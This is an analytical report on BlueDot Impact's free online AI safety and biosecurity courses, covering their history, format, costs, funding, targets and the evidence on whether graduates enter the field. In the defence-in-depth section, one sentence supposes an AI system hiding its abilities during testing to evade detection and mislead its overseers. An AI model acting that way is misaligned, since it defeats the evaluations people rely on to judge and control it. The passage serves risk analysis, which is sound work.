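# BlueDot Impact's theory of change: online courses at scale to build the AI safety workforce

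## What BlueDot Impact is and how its courses work

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and on biosecurity, which means preventing and defending against pandemics. Its stated mission is to "build the workforce that protects humanity". Most of its staff work in San Francisco and London. According to its *About us* page, more than 10,000 people had taken its courses by November 2026.

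"AI safety" means work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on the systems and work on the laws, policies and institutions that govern them. BlueDot does "field-building", which means it tries to increase the number and ability of the people in the field and largely leaves the research and policy work to them. Courses are one way to do this. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* also include workshops, competitions, fellowships and social events.

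BlueDot's theory of change assumes that training thousands of people online will produce a workforce that reduces the risk from AI. A course can fill its places and satisfy its participants without changing what any of them do for a living. Whether the courses achieve their aim therefore depends largely on whom BlueDot admits, what it asks of them and for how long.

### History

In 2021 a handful of people at the University of Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety and, as BlueDot Impact tells the story, had no obvious place to begin. There were no courses and no career paths, and the important arguments lay scattered across the internet. They started reading groups. Out of these came AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online programme of EA Cambridge, the local group of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. (AGI stands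 for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.)

Dewi Erwan ran the programme. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, designed the curriculum and described it in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021). The course consisted of eight weeks of reading followed by a project. The organisers grouped participants by prior knowledge of machine learning and safety, and each group of four to six met for an hour and a half a week. The first half of the course covered the reasons for concern, such as how an AI system might come to pursue goals its designers did not intend. The second half covered technical proposals, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and training systems on human feedback. Only the last week covered governance, although a separate governance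 track followed within months. Around 150 participants and 25 facilitators took part in the round before Ngo's post. EA Cambridge offered each facilitator in the next round $1,000 for two to three hours of work a week over eight weeks.

The team that had done most of the work on these rounds founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 to concentrate solely on courses. Erwan is now its chief executive. The team had also run a course on alternative proteins. In its founding announcement, BlueDot Impact defined its purpose broadly as getting more people to work on some of "the world's most pressing problems" in an informed way. It later narrowed its programme to AI and biosecurity.

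In 2023 BlueDot added courses on AI governance and biosecurity, moved to London, and rebuilt the systems it used to run its courses. According to its plan for 2024, at the start of 2023 the courses were on a static webpage, staff had no reliable record of who did the reading or attended discussions, and moving a student to another group took five to ten minutes of manual work. By the end of the year, BlueDot's own software recorded attendance and let students switch groups without staff help. A team of the same size could launch a course every month, where it had previously needed four to five months.

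The organisation announced an expansion to San Francisco in 2025 and moved its headquarters there in 2026.

### What a participant does

Most people start with a course on the overall situation in AI. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes this course as suitable for three kinds of applicant: specialists in fields such as policy, security or engineering who want to redirect their skills, people already heading for a job in AI safety, and newcomers who intend to make a large change. Anyone may apply, and BlueDot encourages people who are unsure whether they fit to do so. It tells applicants that it cares less about their CV than about what they will do next.

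Admission is selective. BlueDot reviews every application, and its guidance for local groups warns that it will not run an official cohort (a small group that takes a course together) where too few applicants "clear our bar" (BlueDot Impact, 2026). BlueDot picks people partly for their readiness to act, which affects how to interpret any later count of successful graduates.

Accepted participants tell BlueDot when they are free, and it places each of them in a cohort of about eight peers. The course has five units, each with three hours of reading and written exercises followed by a two-hour video discussion led by a facilitator. Participants can take one unit a week alongside a job, or one a day for five days.

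The unit titles in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* give a fair idea of the content:

- The Race to AGI, on what is at stake and on competition between developers;
- Drivers of AI Progress, including how progress could accelerate from here;
- Pathways to Harm, which covers loss of control over AI systems, authoritarianism and the misuse of biology;
- Strategies for the AGI Transition, with a lesson on objections to them;
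- Start Contributing, in which participants choose a focus, study one area more deeply and write a plan for what they will do next.

BlueDot wants participants to leave the course with an opinion about which threats matter and a concrete next step, and this aim is clearest in the last unit. Those who finish receive a certificate and can stay in touch with other alumni through BlueDot's online community, where job openings and proposals for joint projects circulate.

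Most of what participants read is publicly available online. A place in a cohort adds a deadline, other people to argue with and someone who knows the field. In its plan for 2024, BlueDot similarly described the discussions as a way to clear up uncertainties, form relationships and get people to do the reading.

Facilitators are therefore the hardest part of the model to scale. In about early 2024, BlueDot began hiring "Teaching Fellows" on short contracts, each of whom leads five to ten cohorts. With eight participants per cohort, one fellow can take 40 to 80 people through a course. This partly explains how an organisation with four or five permanent staff could teach thousands.

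### From one long course to several short ones

BlueDot's courses in 2023 and 2024 lasted longer, taking about five hours a week for two to three months, with a project phase towards the end. BlueDot kept them part-time because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to already have demanding jobs. BlueDot said the projects were unstructured and unhelpful in its February 2023 AI alignment course, but much better by its pandemics course that October.

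In 2025 the organisation decided that this was not enough. OpenAI had announced its o3 model the previous December, with results in coding, mathematics and reasoning that surprised many experts. BlueDot interviewed more than fifty people in the field and set out the resulting plan in its *Course portfolio vision* (2025): a two-hour starter course, four foundational courses, and advanced programmes to follow. One of the four was to be Defensive Engineering, for people who build resilient infrastructure, but the four facilitated courses BlueDot listed in 2026 include Biosecurity instead.

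By late 2026 a participant could choose from the following. The entries for Biosecurity, the Project Sprint and The Future of AI are based on BlueDot Impact's July 2026 course list.

| Course | Time | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours, over 5 days or 5 weeks | People new to AI safety, from any background |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Researchers, engineers and early-career technical people |
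| Frontier AI Governance | 40 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Technical people interested in policy; professionals in law, security, economics and similar fields |
| Biosecurity | 30 hours | Engineers, scientists, policy professionals and entrepreneurs; no biology needed |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 hours, with weekly mentoring | People who can code, preferably after the technical course |
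| The Future of AI | 2 hours, alone and at one's own pace | Anyone |

In July, BlueDot still listed the governance course at 25 hours. By November, its *Frontier AI Governance* asked for around 40, with four to five hours of preparation before each discussion.

The shorter format appears to remove little teaching. Reynolds, a participant in the early 2023 alignment course, put the expected work at about 30 hours over eight weeks in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, only a little more than AGI Strategy now requires. The schedule and the project have changed more. Participants can now finish the entry course in a working week, and without producing a piece of research or engineering.

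The project has become a separate course with its own application. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* presents this course, the Project Sprint, as the next step for its graduates, who work with an expert during the sprint on "a real contribution to the field". A technical participant who takes AGI Strategy, the technical course and then the sprint spends about 85 hours in total, more than the old course required, but only those who apply again at each stage will take all three. BlueDot also uses the courses to look for promising people, whom it introduces to hiring managers and the heads of fellowships (temporary, usually paid research placements).

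BlueDot lets any group copy, adapt and teach its curricula if the group credits BlueDot and does not present the course as official. Early in 2024, BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups were doing so. A recent example is AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which meets in person on five Monday evenings between 23 November and 21 December 2026, with 10 to 12 participants. People in such groups get the readings and discussion, but they would have to apply to an official cohort to get BlueDot's certificate and career support.

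### Participants and staff

BlueDot's timeline lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. If these are yearly figures, they add up to 4,800, which is consistent with the total of about 5,000 that BlueDot published in 2025. But they imply only 1,300 people by the end of 2023, whereas BlueDot stated in its plan for 2024 that over 2,000 had already graduated from the AI safety courses alone. Courses in the first months of 2024 may account for some of the difference.

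The timeline has no separate number for 2025. An advertisement for BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations* post, from shortly before the San Francisco office was due to open in early 2026, mentions over 6,000 people. The figure was over 7,000 in April 2026 and over 10,000 in November. In December, BlueDot's page for AGI Strategy had both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. Some of BlueDot's texts were plainly out of date, such as its July 2026 course list, which still had 5,000. Even so, growth was fast in 2026, with roughly 3,000 or more new participants between April and November.

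"Trained" is a loose word here. BlueDot uses it for people who have taken a course, and not all of them need have finished.

The permanent staff stayed very small until recently. BlueDot Impact had four full-time employees according to a 2025 job advertisement, and five according to its *Startup studio*, apparently from late that year. It still had only seven in June 2026, according to its *Work with us*, and planned to reach 20. By November it had 20 and intended to grow to 50 within twelve months. Only seven of the 20 appear under "Courses" in its staff list. The others run in-person programmes, make grants, look for talented people or manage the organisation.

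### Money

BlueDot's courses are free for participants and funded by philanthropy. For most of BlueDot's history, the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It made grants to BlueDot in July 2023 and August 2024. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support (2024)* lists the second grant as £3,867,018 (about $4,977,548) over two years, which matches the $5M that BlueDot gives for 2024. The grant may have been reduced later. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* entry lists it as $2,468,511 and notes, without explanation, that the amount changed in February 2025.

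A much larger grant followed in 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started, records $25,649,888 over three years (roughly $8.5M a year) for general support, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. In a job advertisement that year, BlueDot said its funding totaled $35M, all from Open Philanthropy.

By November 2026 the total stood at $71M, so about $36M had arrived in little more than a year, more than BlueDot had raised in all the years before. The source of this money is unclear, and BlueDot's timeline has no entry for it. Coefficient Giving is an obvious candidate. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) mentions it as a donor to BlueDot, but gives no date or amount.

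These sums do not give a cost per participant, because BlueDot has not yet spent everything it has raised, also pays for in-person programmes, and has awarded $12.6M in grants for career changes and new projects.

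## BlueDot's case for training many more people

BlueDot's argument starts from a shortage of people, which it has described in different ways. In a 2024 appeal to donors, it argued that no single group has both the ability and the incentive to steer powerful new technologies. It said that governments pay too little to attract the best people and train their staff poorly, and that technology companies hire very able people but are pushed by competition to move fast and cut corners. BlueDot therefore proposed to train "influential decision-makers" in both.

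BlueDot Impact's later case is simpler and concerns the size of the workforce as a whole. In a 2026 job advertisement, BlueDot called the gap between the speed of AI progress and the growth of the safety workforce "the most dangerous mismatch of our time". In the 2024 appeal, it already discussed training thousands of people, but it sought those with influence over important decisions.

### Three steps from applicant to worker

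In its plan for 2024, BlueDot Impact divided its theory of change into three steps, all of which have to work: find great people, motivate and equip them, and connect them to opportunities.

BlueDot needs the right people to hear about its courses, and then has to recognise them among the applicants. At the start of 2023 it still relied entirely on word of mouth. Jones (2024), who led BlueDot's alignment course, reported the results of paid advertising for it in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*. Each accepted applicant cost about £228 through LinkedIn and £345 through Twitter. Reddit cost £1,575 per application, and BlueDot accepted none of those applicants.

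The second step takes place in the course, where participants weigh the arguments for taking a risk seriously, learn ways to assess risks and possible responses, and get an overview of who is working on what. Jones judged that participants in the June 2024 course picked up context, meaning knowledge of the field, very well, but rated the course "okay, but not excellent" on motivation and skills. Some participants failed to grasp why the risks could be catastrophic, and half did not submit a project. Most people's research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, went from poor to okay.

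This weakness is serious because, according to Jones, many hiring managers had told BlueDot that newcomers lack critical thinking, clear writing and research taste. The course was therefore best at teaching knowledge of the field and weaker at teaching the skills that employers found missing. BlueDot considered admitting only people who already had those skills, but few applicants would have qualified. Jones's ratings were subjective, and BlueDot has since redesigned its courses. However, the shorter courses have no built-in project and leave less time to practise research and writing.

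The third step is to connect graduates with work. BlueDot encourages participants to decide what to do next, and has shared data about them with organisations such as Anthropic, the AI safety research centre Constellation and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which can then look for candidates. Its main early evidence that people get through all three steps is a follow-up of one 2022 course. BlueDot counted 37% of participants in AI safety roles two years later, up from 5% at the start.

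### Why the courses are free and how BlueDot keeps them cheap

BlueDot's courses are part-time and online to suit the people it hopes to find. People with demanding jobs can fit them around work, and people who live far from any centre of AI safety work can take part. By mid-2024, participants had come from 120 countries.

BlueDot considered charging for its courses but decided against an upfront fee. Fees would have made it less dependent on grants and shown whether participants valued the courses. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, described interviews in which staff asked people what price would seem suspiciously low and what price would be too high. The answers varied too much for any one price to suit everyone, with the lowest acceptable price ranging from $10 to $500 and the highest from $85 to $2,000. Graduates valued the course far more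 than applicants did, but by then they had no reason to pay. Several potentially very strong participants said a fee would stop them from taking part, especially students and civil servants, whose employers tend not to cover such costs.

Free courses can grow only if each place is cheap. In a review of its 2022 alignment course, BlueDot Impact put the cost at roughly £440 per student. The figure rose to £1,200 in 2023, and BlueDot expected it to fall to £550 in 2024. The cost probably rose because a small team rebuilt the software and designed two new courses in 2023 while training only about 800 people. The £550 estimate, then about $700, is roughly consistent with BlueDot's 2024 appeal to donors, in which a donation of $200,000 to $400,000 was to pay for one round of a course with 400 students, or $500 to $1,000 each.

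BlueDot does not appear to have published a newer cost per student. It also doesn't explain which costs the three figures include, so they may not be fully comparable. All three are costs per participant, and the cost per career change is higher. If one participant in ten moved into AI safety because of the course, a cost of £550 per student would mean £5,500 per additional worker.

The savings come mainly from automating administration and from spreading each facilitator over many groups:

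- **Applications.** In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact's *Tech Lead*, the organisation described an AI tool that cut the staff time needed to review 1,000 applications from ten working days to two. With an eight-hour day, that is about one minute per application.
- **Scheduling.** Software matches participants by experience and by the times they are free. In the March 2024 alignment course, participants asked to switch cohorts 1,052 times, and staff had to step in for only 15% of those requests.
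- **Teaching.** In BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance*, the organisation offered £27 to £40 an hour. At those rates, the ten hours of discussion in AGI Strategy would cost about £34 to £50 per participant in a group of eight, not counting preparation.
- **Operations.** For its main AI safety programmes in early 2025, BlueDot sought one full-time specialist to handle communications, support and certificates. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist* describes much of the routine work as "largely automated".

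Automation has caused problems too. In the March 2024 course, BlueDot introduced a system to remove participants who missed two sessions in a row. A bug made it remove some participants by mistake and email them that they had been removed, which created extra work for staff. Faults in the online course platform were the most common complaint in that round's final survey.

BlueDot may find it harder to cut the cost of recruitment than the cost of teaching. LinkedIn advertising cost £228 per accepted applicant, about two fifths of the £550 that BlueDot expected to spend on each student in 2024. Referrals cost much less, but BlueDot cannot increase them at will.

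### Whether one large provider discourages local groups

Low costs per student favour a single central provider. This worries some organisers of local AI safety groups, the kind of group BlueDot itself grew out of. They mostly object to how others respond to BlueDot. When someone proposes to run a course in their own city or university, experienced field-builders and even grantmakers often ask why they don't simply send people to BlueDot. The organisers think this discourages people who would have reached a different audience, tried new methods and learned to run an organisation.

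BlueDot also turns many people away. In March 2025 it accepted 28% of applicants to its 12-week alignment course and 47% of applicants to its 12-week governance course. For the 2022 alignment course, it made 342 offers from 450 applications (76%). Some of the people it rejects are promising but write poor applications, and anyone who missed a deadline in early 2025 could wait months for the next round. Such people can take a local course instead.

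Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, agreed with much of this. Erwan called it a mistake to stay out of an area because another organisation works there. Erwan described BlueDot as a tiny team of six doing one narrow thing, said the field needs far more teams, and wished for a direct rival, arguing that competition had improved both Adidas and Puma.

BlueDot has also tried to help local groups beyond letting them use its curricula. In its 2024 appeal to donors, it noted that the groups' organisers worked from outdated readings and spent hundreds of hours on avoidable administration. It planned to open its platform to them in 2025, which would also have given BlueDot data on promising students.

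The objection is a good reason for funders to support local courses as well, but a weak reason for BlueDot to grow more slowly. BlueDot's growth in 2025 does support the organisers on one point, which is that a field relying on one provider has few alternatives when that provider falls short of its plans. BlueDot's stretch goal for 2025 was 10,000 participants, but around the end of that year its published total for all years was just over 6,000. Unless that figure was badly out of date, BlueDot missed the goal by a wide margin.

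### A workforce for five layers of defence

By then BlueDot had changed its view of what the courses should cover. Its 2025 course plan, written in response to OpenAI's o3, listed the questions it had asked experts. They included how soon AI could pose major risks, how much it will cost to keep systems under control, how fast dangerous capabilities will spread, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

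The experts disagreed about strategy. Those most worried about malicious users leaned towards government control over the training and use of AI, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred decentralised development combined with efforts to make society more resilient.

BlueDot responded with "defence in depth", an idea from safety engineering. A nuclear reactor has a containment vessel, backup cooling and emergency control rods, so that a single failure need not cause a disaster. BlueDot proposed five such layers for AI:

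| Layer | Aim | Examples of the work | Workers BlueDot lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop unsafe or hostile actors from building unacceptably dangerous systems | Controls on computing power, regulation, treaties | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
| Detect | Find out what systems can do before they cause harm | Capability tests, interpretability, audits | Interpretability researchers, evaluators, compliance auditors |
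| Constrain | Keep systems under control even if they have dangerous abilities | Alignment and control techniques, protection against misuse | Control engineers, alignment researchers, red-teamers (who attack systems to find weaknesses) |
| Withstand | Make society resilient to AI-enabled threats | Stronger biosecurity and cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity experts, cybersecurity specialists, crisis responders |
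| Adapt | Manage the social changes and spread the benefits | Economic reform, new forms of governance | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

The threats go beyond AI systems escaping human control. *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), an Into AI Safety podcast episode with BlueDot's product manager, centred on catastrophic terrorism, the concentration of wealth and power, and weaker human oversight in dangerous settings such as war.

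BlueDot argues that the field should train many kinds of people because nobody knows which layers of defence will work. It wrote that each layer needs "dozens of specialisations", and that the field therefore needs "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers". Under this plan, BlueDot also doesn't have to choose between the experts' strategies.

The reactor comparison only works if the layers fail independently, and they may not. An AI system that can hide its abilities during testing would get past "detect" and could also mislead the people trying to constrain it. More staff in both layers would then provide less protection than if the layers failed independently. The last two layers are more independent, since respirators and secure power grids are useful whatever has gone wrong with the AI.

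### Where the figure of 100,000 comes from

When BlueDot Impact announced its startup studio in late 2025, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said the number must reach 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios". That would require the field to more than double every year, which raises the question of whether it could employ so many people.

BlueDot gave no calculation for the target. Its five-layer model comes closest to an argument, but it supports having many specialisations and provides little basis for deciding how many people each one needs. If every layer had 50 specialisations, a workforce of 100,000 would mean 400 people per specialisation, and BlueDot does not explain why the right number is 400 rather than 40.

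The starting figure is also uncertain. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, of whom 300 did technical research. One reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations. By November 2026, BlueDot spoke of "a few thousand people". A better count would change the required growth rate but would not explain the target.

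In the same announcement, BlueDot analysed one problem, an attack with several engineered pathogens, in the kind of detail a workforce estimate needs. Governments would order people to stay at home, but this would only work while others kept supplying food, water and energy. Those workers would stay at home too if they expected to catch the disease and infect their families. They would need good respirators, and BlueDot found no stockpiles for critical workers outside healthcare.

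BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working full-time on such stockpiles, and estimated that North America might need to spend $1 billion to $20 billion on them. To address this clearly neglected problem, BlueDot wanted experienced entrepreneurs, domain experts, a few capable generalists and a very large amount of money. It did not call for thousands of graduates. If other problems are similar, the field may need a few founders first and a large workforce later, once those founders have work for it.

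### From courses to founders and grants

BlueDot's newer programmes are consistent with that order. It launched AGI Strategy in 2025 alongside a $1 million fund, and within two months the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures. BlueDot invited a handful to in-person "incubator weeks" to develop their ideas. Its first $130,000 in grants went towards a tool for assessing risk in AI insurance and towards better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

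These founders came with their own ideas. In a second experiment, the startup studio, BlueDot would instead study a problem in depth, starting with the respirators, and then look for a serial entrepreneur to solve it. It avoided junior candidates because "the best predictor of future success is past success". The incubator weeks have continued, and the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed one in London with a May 2026 deadline.

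According to BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, the first 77 Rapid Grants averaged about $650, and most paid for computing power for participants' research. BlueDot came to see some of the less typical grants as its best, and began to treat the programme as a set of small bets on talented people. Staff sometimes approached people and urged them to apply. BlueDot first raised the maximum to $10,000, and by November 2026 it was offering up to $20,000, as well as larger grants for new projects, media work and people changing careers.

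The career grants are the biggest departure from cheap courses. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who will work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Applicants must show that they are already taking concrete steps, but need not have taken a BlueDot course. Recipients report weekly and receive advice and introductions. BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million across 84 of these grants. The average grant, about $63,000, would have paid for roughly 90 course places at the cost BlueDot expected in 2024.

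BlueDot now also has a "Talent Investing" team, with a head and a biosecurity specialist. Erwan's mentoring suggests what kind of recruitment BlueDot has in mind. In MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a page for applicants to the MATS research fellowship, he offers to supervise people who want to found a company or to persuade particular groups, such as elite military units or mathematics olympiad winners, to enter the field.

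### Whether throughput is still the aim

BlueDot still wants to teach far more people. In a job advertisement from early 2025, it planned to bring AI safety education "to millions" that year and to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles. By the summer, the goal had become to teach about 100,000 people a year by 2027. This figure refers to people taking The Future of AI, a short course they complete alone, and is separate from the workforce target of 100,000. The course can introduce the subject but hardly prepare anyone for a job.

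BlueDot's more relevant target was to place over 4,000 people in AI safety work by 2027. Meeting it would supply only about 4% of the 100,000 workers BlueDot says the field needs. A recruiter's 2026 advertisement, Jack and Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, describes growth in the courses from 3,000 to more than 10,000 participants a year.

The role of the courses has changed. In a mid-2025 job advertisement, *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*, BlueDot called them "just one tool". The specialist was to spend 30% of the time designing training, 30% placing graduates, 20% finding talent and 20% working out what the field needs. In the 2026 advertisement that warned of a dangerous mismatch, BlueDot also said that "training alone isn't enough".

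In *About this blog*, BlueDot Impact now describes its strategy as making sure that the most important problems "have capable owners". It still presents talent as the bottleneck, but advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. Under this strategy, training many people is mainly a way to find unusual ones. Someone who learns a great deal and returns to their old job adds little to it, while one graduate who takes charge of a neglected problem could justify the cost of hundreds of places.

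## Whether the courses lead people into AI safety work

BlueDot's strategy depends on some participants changing careers because they took a course. Its only detailed public study of what participants did afterwards covers a 2022 course.

### The 2022 alignment course

The organisers received 450 applications and made 342 offers. BlueDot Impact estimated from CVs and application forms that 18 of the people offered places already worked on AI safety. Staff later searched each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people now worked roughly full-time on AI safety, 105 more than at the start.

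BlueDot published the result as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%. The 342 were all the people BlueDot had offered a place, whether or not they finished, so the percentage among those who completed the course could well be higher. But the organisers did not reliably know who attended in 2022, so some of the 123 may have seen little of the course. BlueDot also did not publish how many people answered the survey.

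BlueDot then considered how many of the 105 owed their new work to the course. In their applications, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career and had either other plans or none. BlueDot compared those plans with their later careers and survey answers, and judged that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be working in AI safety. In the study's conclusion, however, it credited the course with all 20. The other 85 had already wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot believes the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them.

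The cost per career change depends on which of these people one counts. At roughly £440 per student, 342 places cost about £150,000. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20, and more if only most of the 20 count. Dividing by 105 assumes that BlueDot caused every new career, while dividing by 20 assumes that the course contributed nothing to the other 85.

BlueDot did not estimate how much sooner the 85 found work because of the course. If it saved them six months on average, it added about 42 years of work, roughly as much as 20 extra people could do in two years. If it saved them a few weeks, the £7,500 figure is more accurate.

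The 105 are also a lot of people for one course. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the whole field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, so this course would have supplied a number equal to about a quarter of that within two years. The course may have been a very common way into the field, which is plausible because there were few others. BlueDot may also have counted people whom that analysis left out.

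AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams, commissioned an outside study of its results that gives some idea of whether these numbers are reasonable. Holton researched participants' careers before and after the camp and judged whether those who became researchers would have done so without it. Holton estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. BlueDot's result is similar, at 20 of 342 people, or 6%. But both results depend on judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and BlueDot counted any AI safety work while Holton counted only researchers.

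### Later claims about graduates' jobs

BlueDot does not appear to have published a similar study of any later course. In 2024 it had an internal project, which Jones called "operation priority paths", to get closer to measuring its real effect, but it does not seem to have released any results. It has instead published a series of short claims.

| Date | People trained by then | Claim |
|---|---|---|
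| 2025 | About 5,000 | About 1,000 work in "high-impact jobs" |
| March 2026 | Over 6,000 | 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course |
| Spring 2026 | Over 7,000 | "Hundreds" work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Late 2026 | Over 10,000 | 25% of graduates, as in March |
| Late 2026 | Over 10,000 | "100s" are working on making AI go well |

BlueDot Impact's 2025 course plan counted 1,000 people in relevant jobs, or 20% of everyone it had trained. The total covered biosecurity as well as AI. BlueDot did not say how many people already had such jobs when they applied, so the 1,000 may include some who did.

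BlueDot Impact's homepage now gives most prominence to the claim that a quarter of graduates find impactful roles. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method behind the claim. BlueDot Impact was already using the same percentage in March 2026 and kept it as the number of alumni grew by thousands. The percentage may have been calculated for one group of graduates and never updated.

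It cannot mean that a quarter of everyone BlueDot has trained, or about 2,500 people, works full-time on AI safety. In an October 2026 interview with Erwan, BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people work full-time to make AI go well, so BlueDot's alumni would make up nearly the whole field.

The figure on BlueDot Impact's technical course page fits the size of the field better. If "100s" means 200 to 999, then 2% to 10% of the 10,000 are working on making AI go well. Both claims can be true if "impactful roles" include many jobs outside AI safety, or if "graduates" are a much smaller group than the people trained. However, BlueDot said in a 2026 job advertisement that it had hundreds of graduates at just three employers, two of which also employ many people who do no safety work.

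The claims also differ in how long people had to find a job. The 2022 participants had about two years, the 25% figure is based on six months, and BlueDot gave no period for the other claims. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether BlueDot's results have improved since 2022.

### The missing comparison group

Counting the jobs people hold after a course doesn't show what they would have done without it. The 2022 participants were interested enough in AI safety to apply, and the organisers had selected them. ChatGPT then came out in November 2022, AI became daily news, and the field grew. This weakens even BlueDot's best evidence, the 20 people with no earlier plans, because someone who had not considered an AI safety career in January 2022 could easily have done so a year later without taking a course. BlueDot was also judging its own work, partly from what alumni told it.

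Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, acknowledged in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organisers will never know which later steps it caused. Thomas-Walters agrees that surveys of participants cannot show this, but argues that programmes could learn much from records they already have. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part.

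Thomas-Walters proposes following applicants who only just missed a place. Programmes score their applicants and admit those above a cut-off, and people just above and just below it should be much alike. If more of those just above it work in AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably caused the difference. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The outcomes are mostly visible on LinkedIn and in publication lists, so the study would need no survey, though a programme should get applicants' consent or document another legal ground for using their data.

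The method works best if scores are imprecise near the cut-off, and some evidence suggests they are. Thomas-Walters cites an exercise in which a senior researcher later re-rated 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who had done best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Most fellowships are too small to do this alone. A typical MATS round has upwards of 100 fellows, and ARENA, a technical training programme, has 30 places. BlueDot is much better placed because it teaches thousands of people a year and turns many others away. It could even look up the 108 people it rejected in 2022, using the same methods as for the 342 it accepted. That comparison would be rough, because a course that accepts three quarters of its applicants mostly rejects the weakest. Recent rounds would give a better comparison because their acceptance rates are lower.

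The study would measure the effect of getting a place in a particular round. The effect of the curriculum itself could be larger, because rejected applicants can read it online, join a local group or apply again, and BlueDot accepts some people on their third or fourth attempt.

A lottery among suitable applicants would be stronger evidence, because only chance would decide who got in. Some people discussing the audit thought this would be unfair to the best candidates. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, had practical objections. MATS depends on senior researchers who volunteer as mentors and choose their own fellows. Kidd also thinks AGI may be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to use a round on weaker candidates.

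These objections are weaker for BlueDot. Its participants don't take up months of a senior researcher's time, and it has run courses monthly since 2025. Instead of turning away those who lose the lottery, it could make them wait six months, which is exactly long enough to test its claim about graduates finding impactful roles. If the course raised the share of people who find such a role from 5% to 10%, a lottery with about 430 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. BlueDot could recruit that many people in a fraction of a year.

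The main scientific objection to studying borderline applicants is that a few graduates may account for most of a programme's value, and the study would miss them because they were never near the cut-off. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, guessed that the best three participants out of 15 often contribute more than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best participants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help.

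This disagreement matters for BlueDot because it increasingly looks for exceptional people. A funder could use a study of borderline applicants to decide whether to pay for more places, but would learn little from it about whether BlueDot finds founders who would otherwise have done something else. BlueDot would have to include strong applicants in the lottery to find that out.

Even a career change that the course clearly caused adds little if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that had come close to addressing this question. The charity reported 15 placements in which the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

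### Attendance, projects and the shorter format

BlueDot has published more about how well its courses run than about their effect on careers. The most detailed recent review covers the June 2024 alignment course. Jones explained that graduates often need more training before they can contribute much to the field, so BlueDot judged the course by short-term measures such as attendance and project quality.

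In that round 67% of participants attended session 8, down from 71% in March 2024. Half submitted a project, compared with 36% in March and 17% in February 2023. Judges rated 56% of the submissions as high-quality, so 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, nearly twice the share in March.

Jones thought more guidance might explain the improvement. BlueDot had given participants templates for proposals and write-ups, asked them to set weekly goals, and kept them in the same cohort throughout. Jones was still lukewarm about the course's effect on motivation and skills.

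Some facilitators said the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough, and Jones agreed. One facilitator doubted whether the techniques it taught would help people address the fundamental problems of alignment. Participants gave the highest ratings to the readings on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, but that session also drew the most complaints because several people found the readings too hard. Some participants wanted more coding. BlueDot has since replaced the course these criticisms describe.

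The shorter courses, which last five days or five weeks, should reduce dropout, one of the problems Jones described. As people left over the weeks, BlueDot had to disband cohorts that became too small, which frustrated participants and facilitators. The June course was a week longer than the March one, and Jones thought the extra week had probably lowered attendance.

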